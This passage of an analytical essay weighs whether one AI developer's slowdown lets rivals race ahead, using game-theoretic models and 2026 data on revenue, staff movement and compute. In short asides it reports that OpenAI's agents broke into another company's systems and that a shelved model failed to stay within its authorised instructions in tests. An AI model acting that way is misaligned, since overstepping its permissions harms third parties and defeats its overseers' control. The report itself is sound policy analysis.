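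Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly 3*B*, which is on the boundary. Slight restraint by one of the three companies therefore doesn't change the others' pace, and only large restraint slows them. If the prize were worth less than *B*, the same formula implies that the two rivals would speed up even if the third company withdrew completely, so leakage would be positive. Nobody has measured how the value of commercial leadership in AI compares with the value of a company that fails to win it, so even the sign of the leakage rate is uncertain.

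Companies in this model also react to safety progress by speeding up. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive for everyone and the companies kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent. A developer that slows down and shares what it learns should therefore expect its rivals to use part of the benefit to go faster.

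Gan finds one arrangement in which the companies would slow to the common rule's pace without the rule. If each published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of what it added. In practice, companies release their findings late and keep some research private. Their releases also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out.

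### Lower risk, and what the model omits

Gan repeats the exercise for a race that ends in catastrophe only 25 per cent of the time. The racing hurdle drops to 1.7 per cent a month, which is about 7 times the common rule's hurdle, compared with 33 times before. A common rule now lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. If one company kept to the common rule's pace and its rivals did not react, the formula gives a chance of about 18.5 per cent, which achieves roughly three-tenths of that reduction. One company's share of the possible improvement therefore does not depend much on how dangerous the race is.

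If the danger is below about 12 per cent, the model breaks down, because no value of κ makes the companies choose the 50 per cent research share that Gan assumes. Impatience and indifference to other companies' losses would already push them past that share. Many AI researchers put the danger below 12 per cent, and if they are right, a careful company's rivals would be racing hard even without a prize. The model also fails if the stretch lasts less than about 13 months.

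Other omissions matter more for leakage. The model's companies ignore revenue from customers, so one that slows loses no sales to rivals. Each company's compute grows on a fixed schedule, so chips cannot move to a competitor. No company copies another, and none can change course after seeing a rival slow down. Customers, chips and copying are the main ways a slowdown could help rivals, so a small negative leakage rate is less surprising in a model that omits them.

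All three companies in the model are also equally careful, in that they spend the same share on safety and the same research pace is equally dangerous at each. Gan's result therefore cannot test the third premise, that the rival is less careful. It does test the belief that stopping alone is pointless if others carry on, and that belief is false in the model. The world is safer when one company slows, although much less safe than if all three did.

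### Rivals who think themselves safer

The premise of unequal care can affect how rivals behave even if it is mistaken. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the harm from a shared disaster no longer cancels out of the decision when each player believes that its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. The advantage of going first then grows by

*D* × (chance that one's own AI is safe − chance that the rival's is),

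where *D* is the harm a disaster would do to the player. A developer that puts its own chance at 90 per cent and its rival's at 80 gains an extra reason to hurry worth a tenth of *D*. *Strategic Preemption* calls this the saviour premium.

Two developers can each believe the other is less careful, though at most one can be right. The worse the disaster each fears if the other wins, the harder it races, even though that fear ought to restrain it. A careful company that regards its competitor as reckless should consider that the competitor may think the same of it. If slowing down visibly made the first company's models safer, it could weaken the rival's motive to race, but only if the rival believed the models were safer.

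Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated developers who differ in how careful they are. In a population of 100, some always take precautions, some never do, and some begin carefully and then copy whatever their competitor did last. Developers tend to switch to strategies that earn more. Careless developers work *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned.

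When the race is short, so that the final prize far outweighs any income along the way, everyone would be better off being careful if the risk *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But careful behaviour spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes developers 50 per cent faster (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is between the two, carelessness takes over even though it leaves developers worse off as a group, and the presence of developers who copy their competitors does not change that. In a long race with the same risk, careful and copying developers come out ahead.

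In the simulation, developers are least likely to copy a rival's restraint near the end of a race, which is when Alexander's surgical pause would happen. That is discouraging for his proposal, but a hundred developers who copy one another are a poor model of a handful of companies whose leaders know each other and can plan ahead.

### What happens after the rival catches up

A slowdown can also affect what a rival expects to happen next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* works through an example in which the leading firm is slightly ahead and exactly at the safe point. The leader slows to the speed at which safety methods improve, and its rival races until the two are level. If both then keep to the safe speed, the leader has given up a small lead for lasting safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gains only a short safe interval. Its expected profit is then 0.3396 for every unit it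 earns at the start, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed. That 1.5 per cent difference is enough to make a profit-seeking leader race.

Whether firms can expect mutual restraint depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, the leader gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between these thresholds, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. In the example, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9, so both outcomes are stable.

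Restraint is harder to sustain in this middle range when rivals learn about each other's newest AI systems after a delay, because a firm can build up a lead before the other notices. The model does not include a less careful firm, so the hazard depends on how far the most capable AI system is beyond the safe point, regardless of who built it.

### When a leading country pauses and the other sprints

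For governments, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a contest between two states to build superintelligence. Most of the team are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their preprint has not gone through peer review. Each state chooses either to race or to pause, and four quantities determine the outcome:

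- Δ, the capability gap, is the frontrunner's advantage in compute, research and economic strength.
- *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, when the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, when it gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of losing control of the technology, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Both states suffer it.
- σ is the uncertainty about the technology. The larger it is, the less a given lead settles who wins.

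If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The chance of losing control is 15 per cent for a state that races and wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero for a state that pauses and wins. But if a state pauses while its rival races, its odds of winning are divided by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible outcomes, which they call worlds. The table gives the values of *C* that produce each one, calculated from their formulas with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

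| World | What the states do | States are level | Frontrunner has a 90% chance if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

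Opponents of a unilateral slowdown fear subversion. The frontrunner has reason to be careful, because it would probably win anyway and has much to lose from a catastrophe. The laggard has little chance in a straight race, but a better one if the frontrunner slows down. In the example, the frontrunner's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to about 33 per cent.

The danger of losing control nevertheless falls. It is 15 per cent if both states race and 5 per cent if only the laggard does, because the laggard then wins a third of the time and takes a 15 per cent risk. By not racing, the frontrunner cuts that danger by two-thirds but more than triples the chance that its rival wins. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a rival's victory would be, which is the value judgement behind *w* in the break-even condition.

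Roussel and colleagues assume that the two states are equally careless when they race, but their formulas also work if one is more careless than the other. If the frontrunner's risk stays at 15 per cent, its pause makes a catastrophe more likely only when the laggard would lose control more than 58 per cent of the time. In this example, a pause would not raise the risk even if the laggard were three times as reckless as the frontrunner.

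Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, applied the model to Amodei's essay in an opinion column for The New Indian Express. He calls the essay "a Subversion document" because it assumes that China will not stop and asks for chip controls to close the window. He objects that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls. The formulas support him on the laggard's choice. If chip controls raised the frontrunner's chance from 90 to 99 per cent, the laggard would pause only once it put *C* above 4.1, up from 3.7. But the laggard's sprint would succeed about 4 per cent of the time, down from 33, so the controls would still protect a frontrunner that paused.

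Sinha also notes that when Bessent and Trump say nothing else matters if China wins, they are setting *W* to its maximum, which leaves the least room for restraint. With *W* at 0.7, the laggard in the example would pause once *C* passed 2.3.

The four worlds describe careful development better than they describe a ban. A state that "pauses" in this model can still win while its rival races, and in the example it does so two-thirds of the time. Even if both pause, one of them builds superintelligence. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build it only makes a lead less likely to bring victory, and one state always wins. The states also choose once and at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's pause. The loser stops work once the winner has finished.

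*C* also depends on belief, since a government acts on the cost it perceives. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter, the new AI safety institutes, and polls, including one in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and it predates President Trump's description of the fears as a hoax. In the Subversion world, the laggard's belief decides whether both states pause, so the most important evidence would have to come from China.

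## Customers and revenue: what the delays of 2026 cost

In Gan's model, a company that slows down loses no customers, but a real AI company can lose them to a rival that kept working. If a developer holds back its next model while a rival releases one that is better or cheaper, some buyers will switch. The rival then has more to spend on chips and researchers and the slower developer has less, so the gap between them closes faster than it would from the delay alone. Lost sales therefore raise *q*₁, the rival's chance of reaching advanced AI first when the careful developer slows down.

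This happens only if a better rival model appears during the delay, buyers choose it because it is better, and the developer needs their money for its next model. A developer that keeps a finished model off the market can lose sales at once, but one that postpones pretraining, the first and usually most compute-intensive stage of building a model, loses none until the date the finished model would have gone on sale.

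### What keeps customers and what lets them leave

Large customers buy under contract, which makes them slower to switch to another developer. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, reported in June that businesses brought in 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 customers had contracts worth over a million dollars a year. It also estimated that existing customers were spending 40 per cent more than a year earlier, even after subtracting those who had left. Customers' tools also make switching slower. According to Martin Cid Magazine, Claude's skill at writing and reviewing code has made it the default for many engineering teams. A team that has built its instructions and automatic checks around one model has to test them again before it changes to another.

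Contracts bind customers less than these figures suggest. Metered use brought in about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, $13.1 billion of $16.3 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Metered customers pay for each token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Unless their contracts set a minimum, they can keep their accounts open and send most of their work elsewhere.

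Resellers make it even easier for customers to leave. OpenRouter gives developers access to several hundred models from competing companies, so switching suppliers there taklittle more than changing the model name. The big cloud companies that resell Claude also have their own competing models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic had warned investors that these companies might favour their own products in pricing, placement or access to computing power.

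Safety measures can drive customers away even without a delay. Amodei says that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use them in their sales pitches. He also believes that caution can attract business. In an essay quoted by Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, Amodei says that some job candidates chose Anthropic for its responsible practices and that customers sometimes do the same.

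### The wait before ChatGPT

The best-known costly delay came before those of 2026. Google demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not open it to the public, partly out of caution and partly because it had a search business to protect. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google rushed out its own chatbot within months, but OpenAI kept a huge audience and now reports 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's head start did not last among businesses. In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of the companies that use Ramp, a provider of corporate payment cards, paid Anthropic, nearly three times the share of a year earlier. The share that paid OpenAI was 40.6 per cent, the same as the year before.

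### Mythos, February to June

The delays of 2026 are easier to date, but their effect on revenue is hard to isolate because nobody can observe what the same company would have earned without the delay. They lasted between two weeks and about four months, and during most of them the company kept selling its existing products. Rivals were also releasing new models every few weeks anyway.

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, but until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking, it gave access only to selected partners working on cyber defence. In October, replying to criticism of the company's conduct on safety from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei described this delay and wrote that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

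Anthropic's revenue rose about 140 per cent during those months, from $4.8 billion in the first quarter to the roughly $11.5 billion that the first-half total implies for the second. In late May, with Mythos still off general sale, Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company ahead of OpenAI in June, thanks largely to its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting".

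Growth slowed after the general release. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up about 45 per cent on the quarter before. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes most of the slowdown to how Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, the Fable model had problems with its data retention rules, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that business use dips in the summer. Companies' spending on Anthropic's models through Ramp fell 13 per cent in September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra.

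Customers respond to which model is best, as the argument about lost sales assumes, yet four months of restraint had no visible effect on revenue. One likely reason is that buyers had few better alternatives. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that on 2 June, while expanding the partner programme by about 150 organisations, Anthropic said many other companies might have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's older models were also selling well.

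Amodei describes a different kind of loss, in which Anthropic spent several months building safeguards when it could have been selling a model that few others could match. By early October, Anthropic itself was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly equalled Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Without the delay, Anthropic might have grown even faster in the spring, but its actual revenue can't show whether it would have.

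Amodei also had reason to stress the cost, because he was defending his company's record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. If Anthropic would have had to restrict Mythos anyway, that restriction is weaker evidence of what voluntary restraint costs.

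### OpenAI's two pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training twice after security incidents involving its own AI agents. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By 25 September it had paused training of its latest models again, Associated Press reported. Three days later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its instructions authorised.

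Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have gone on sale. Astra entered the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of model ability in second place, behind Fable 5.2, so the missing release did not push OpenAI far down the rankings.

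OpenAI said that its annualised revenue rose more than 70 per cent in the third quarter and that the part from business customers doubled. The quarter included both pauses, but also the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which probably accounts for much of the growth. Customers do not see a paused training run. They could notice a missing model, but GPT-6.1 was due in October, after the quarter had ended. The October figure from Ramp does not settle whether the delays lost OpenAI business either, since a share equal to the previous year's could hide a dip of a few weeks.

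### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

Anthropic first disclosed its own delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. It told investors that it had postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported. The weights are the learned parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

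The delay made headlines only on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no incident had prompted it. The company also wanted the time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its aims match those its developers intend. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei added that Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory, and that it was moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work.

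*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up about half the lead of a company three months ahead, but less if its nearest rival also slowed. One commenter on the post thought that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long in the autumn.

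The company also adopted two smaller restraints. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It is also delaying the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve.

Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not change what customers could already buy. Pretraining takes weeks or months, and further training and testing follow it. Any sales lost to the delay will come in 2027, so 2026 revenue figures cannot measure them.

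Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, and that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar ones. The warnings appear among 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs at the University of Florida, observed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The warnings show that Anthropic considers such a loss possible, but not how large or likely it would be.

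Mowshowitz read the filing as a refusal to slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also noted Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves its own successors. A company that believes this can treat a six-week delay as an expense, but it will see a year's delay as a threat to its survival.

### Gemini 4 Neon and one Sunday on OpenRouter

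Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, during Anthropic's delay. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) said it offered frontier-level performance on complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) largely supports this claim. Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding ability, against 58 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The average task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus and $15.47 with Fable.

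Developers on OpenRouter responded within days. On Sunday 29 November they spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026. Google took 51.5 per cent of spending on the two companies' models, up more than ten points in a week, according to CFi.CN's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). A month earlier its share had been about a quarter, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026). OpenRouter's head of insights attributed the shift mainly to Gemini's performance on difficult coding tasks and thought price mattered less.

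This is how customers would leave a developer that fell behind, but Anthropic's delay did not cause the shift. The model that Anthropic postponed would not have been on sale in November even if pretraining had begun on time, and Neon would have been just as attractive. The episode is more useful as evidence of speed, because it shows that where switching is easy, a good new model can move a quarter of the spending between two companies in a month. A developer that held back a finished model while a rival released a better one should expect to lose this kind of customer quickly.

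Other kinds of customer may move more slowly, and a single Sunday is a poor sample of them. Ramp's economists found that Sunday accounted for only 6.3 per cent of businesses' weekly token use in the third quarter, so a Sunday total probably overweights hobbyists and very small firms. Even on OpenRouter, the ranking depends on the unit. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that Chinese models handle about two-thirds of the platform's traffic, measured in tokens. In one week DeepSeek's leading model processed 100 trillion tokens, against 6.55 trillion for Claude Opus 5.5. But DeepSeek's model costs about 65 cents per million output tokens and Neon costs $15, so a large share of tokens can bring in a small share of revenue.

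Anthropic still receives 55 per cent of what large companies spend on access to AI models through software connections, according to the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic.

| Measure | Customers covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on Google and Anthropic combined, 29 November | OpenRouter users | Google 51.5%, Anthropic 48.5% |
| Tokens processed | OpenRouter users | Chinese models about two-thirds |
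| Share of firms paying each developer, October | Companies that use Ramp | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% |
| Spending on model access | Large companies | Anthropic 55%, Google 9% |

Google's gains were also small beside Anthropic's total sales. Zonebourse cites an estimate that Antigravity, Google's coding tool, was earning $590 million a year after growing nearly 65 per cent in four weeks. That is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

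### The share price and the missing proof

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy it, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from Amodei's essay. Investors had also been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for five weeks. Still, the rise counts against the idea that the stock market punishes any sign of restraint.

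Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic gave up much. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The products that bring in money this year arrived on schedule. Tech Trenches does accept that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was now calling the usual gap before the next set a pause. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a public deception.

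If part of the six weeks was an ordinary gap between training runs, the delay cost Anthropic less than Amodei implied and gave it less extra time for safety. The uncertainty also matters because rivals are unlikely to match a pause they suspect is fake. Evaluators working inside the company could check the dates, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not yet given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

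### Whether lost sales shrink the next model

Anthropic can afford a short loss of customers. According to Mowshowitz, it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If a delay cost it a tenth of its sales for a year, it would lose about $6.7 billion at the third-quarter rate, or one-twentieth of that reserve. This loss would not force the company to build a smaller model.

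A long decline would be more serious, because Anthropic's costs would not fall with its sales. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with annual sales of about $67 billion at the third-quarter rate.

OpenAI is less able to wait. Freedom Bunker, citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter at about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. OpenAI therefore depends on new investment. It had planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but was struggling to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. One investor in both companies blamed Anthropic's listing, and the report did not mention the pauses as a cause. But a company in OpenAI's position could run short of money for its next model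 if a long pause discouraged investors, even before many customers left.

Amodei also favors guarding a commercial lead because, he argues, a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively from the frontier. Mowshowitz replies that, by Amodei's own account, a company can also do this from second or joint first place. If so, a careful developer could lose some sales to its nearest competitor and still keep most of its influence.

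## Staff and computing power: whether they move to rivals

A slowdown can strengthen a rival even if no customer leaves, because frontier models require experienced researchers and scarce chips, and both can move to the rival. When a researcher leaves the slower developer for a competitor, the competitor gains the work that the first company loses. If a developer cancels a chip order, the supplier may sell those chips to someone else.

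### Why researchers might leave a slower developer

Ambitious researchers may want to work on the strongest models. If their employer postpones its next one, they have less reason to stay, and if they hold its shares, they may also expect those to be worth less. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, observe that the intellectual property at stake when researchers change employers is mainly in the minds of the top ones. A single departure could therefore give a competitor ideas as well as labour.

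The closest evidence comes from researchers who lost compute for reasons unrelated to safety. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in early 2026 OpenAI was moving resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers on other projects were often refused computing time or given too little to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left over the change, as did at least two colleagues. OpenAI's chief research officer disputed this account and said that long-term research still took most of the company's compute. The episode suggests that researchers leave when they lose the resources they need for their work, but it doesn't show that they go wherever progress is fastest, since these people objected to a company concentrating on its main product.

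Two young companies come closer to the feared case. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in February 2025, had lost three co-founders to OpenAI and Meta by January 2026. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started with an emphasis on safety, lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta in June 2025. But Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* notes that Gross left after Meta failed to buy the company. Renbarger and Weber suggest that the people who left both companies may have preferred a certain reward to an uncertain one. These cases show how hard it is for a company without a frontier model to keep staff, and a developer that slowed for too long could end up in that position.

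### Whether caution attracts staff

Amodei believes that Anthropic's responsible practices attract recruits and push rivals to copy those practices. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that he asks recruits who come for this reason to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice that drew them. If he is right, competition for staff can spread caution to rivals.

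Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name the practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead the companies they reject to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. A more serious limit of Amodei's account is that a rival can adopt a safety test or publish a risk report without slowing down. The account is therefore stronger evidence that rivals copy good practices than that they copy a slower pace. Amodei is also an interested party.

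Figures on staff movement favour Anthropic. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies using public information. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many employees stayed at each company for at least two years.

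| Company | Arrivals for each departure | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% (whole company) |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

A fast-growing company will hire many people for each one who leaves, even if plenty leave. Zeki estimates the annual growth of research and engineering staff at about 152 per cent for Anthropic and 97 per cent for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, their ratios of hires to departures imply that Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. So faster growth doesn't fully explain Anthropic's advantage.

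There are several explanations besides caution. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to the freedom it gives researchers and to how much engineers like Claude. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people had left because of rivals' large cash offers, shares in companies about to list, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Anthropic has since listed, so it can no longer offer shares before a listing. But money can't explain everything. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match Meta's highest offers during its aggressive recruiting in 2025 and said that his staff were staying anyway.

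The figures also don't measure the effect of slowing down. In 2025 Anthropic had a reputation for caution but was still releasing models at a competitive pace, so its recruiting record shows at most how much that reputation helped. Some evidence comes from the first half of 2026, when the company was withholding Mythos from general sale. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on protein structure, left for Anthropic in June, and two colleagues from the same project soon followed. Over the year to August, a quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. Restricting one model evidently didn't stop Anthropic recruiting, but it was a frontier developer throughout. Nobody has measured what happens to the staff of a developer that slows down enough to lose its place at the frontier.

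In 2025 DeepMind introduced a stricter review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some of them, to keep competitors from using its findings. Zeki's founder says DeepMind's staffing figures worsened at about the same time, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish. A careful developer might want similar rules, because publishing less makes it harder for others to copy its progress, but it might lose staff as a result. The timing alone doesn't show how much of the decline, if any, was due to the embargo, because DeepMind had other problems too.

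### Where leavers go

Sixty per cent of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If researchers left a careful American company in the same way, most would move to other American companies, some with stronger safeguards than others. Fortune (2026) notes that Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI recruit from a different pool. Zeki finds, though, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is gaining ground in hiring across Asia and the Pacific, where American companies have invested less. Still, recent moves give little support to the 2023 prediction that a pause would send researchers to foreign laboratories. Staff losses are therefore more of a reason to worry about careless companies than about hostile governments.

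### Staff who leave because their employer is moving too fast

A company can also lose staff by racing. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, had previously worked at OpenAI. In UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he accuses both companies of "racing headlong toward a self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two years earlier, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling AI much smarter than people, had left in the same week. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI had given the problem too little compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

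A resignation like Coxon's does not give a rival another researcher if the person leaves the industry, but it may leave the company with fewer people who would argue for stopping, much as Karnofsky feared. A company can still slow down after such departures. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes thought that most of the OpenAI staff who worried about losing control of AI had already left, and was surprised that OpenAI was the first company to slow publicly for safety. But OpenAI had strong reasons to slow, since its agents had just broken into another company's systems. Nobody has counted how many researchers leave because their employer is moving too fast and how many because it is moving too slowly, so even the direction of the net effect on staff is unknown.

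### When a cancelled chip order helps a rival

Unlike a published idea, a chip can be used by only one company at a time. If manufacturers already sell every chip they can make, the chips from a cancelled order go to another buyer, and the electricity and data-centre space set aside for them may also go to other companies. If manufacturers have spare capacity, they can respond to a cancelled order by making fewer chips, and rivals gain little.

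Most cases lie somewhere between, and a simple model of supply and demand shows what matters. A cancelled order makes chips slightly cheaper. Let *d* be the number of extra chips that other buyers take for each small fall in price, and *s* the number by which manufacturers cut production. Other buyers then pick up a share of the cancelled order equal to

*d* / (*s* + *d*).

If manufacturers can't or won't change production, *s* is zero and other buyers take the whole order. If *s* equals *d*, they take half. Some of these buyers will be cloud companies or businesses that don't build frontier models, so a careless rival would get less than this share.

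Companies' statements suggest that compute was short in 2026, which points to a small *s*. In April, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company would not have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. An OpenAI memo, quoted in Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, called compute "a product constraint". Futurism puts OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. Both companies were looking for more, so either would probably have bought chips that the other gave up. No public figures show how much of a cancelled order would reach a rival, and the delays of 2026 don't provide any, because neither company announced that it would buy fewer chips.

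OpenAI planned to use many more chips. In September, soon after it had paused some training, PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reported that the Nvidia chief said there were plans to bring 400,000 chips online, four times the number that trained GPT-6 Astra.

### What keeps chips where they are

Long contracts are one reason a developer that slows down keeps its chips. Anthropic, for example, would have to pay for most of the cloud computing it has ordered even if it trained nothing. A company with no use for its chips might still sublet them or persuade its supplier to take them back, and a rival could then get them. But a company short of compute can use them to serve more customers, run experiments on older models or do more safety research.

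A developer that slows training but keeps its chips frees no compute for rivals. The risk that rivals will get the chips arises mainly when a slowdown includes buying fewer chips, as it would if a company ran out of money or a law capped its total compute. Under a national cap, chips that American companies could no longer use might also go abroad, unless the government restricted their sale.

How a developer uses the chips still matters for safety, as Gan's two versions of a twelve-month pause showed. Using them to serve customers during a pause also earns money for the next model, which may help the company develop faster later.

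### Where OpenAI's chips went in August

OpenAI has published a rare measurement of where computing power goes when a developer restricts work on a model. On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, the company limited work on it to more secure computing environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the weeks before and after the restriction, for the reinforcement learning work that the company analysed. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been allocated about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

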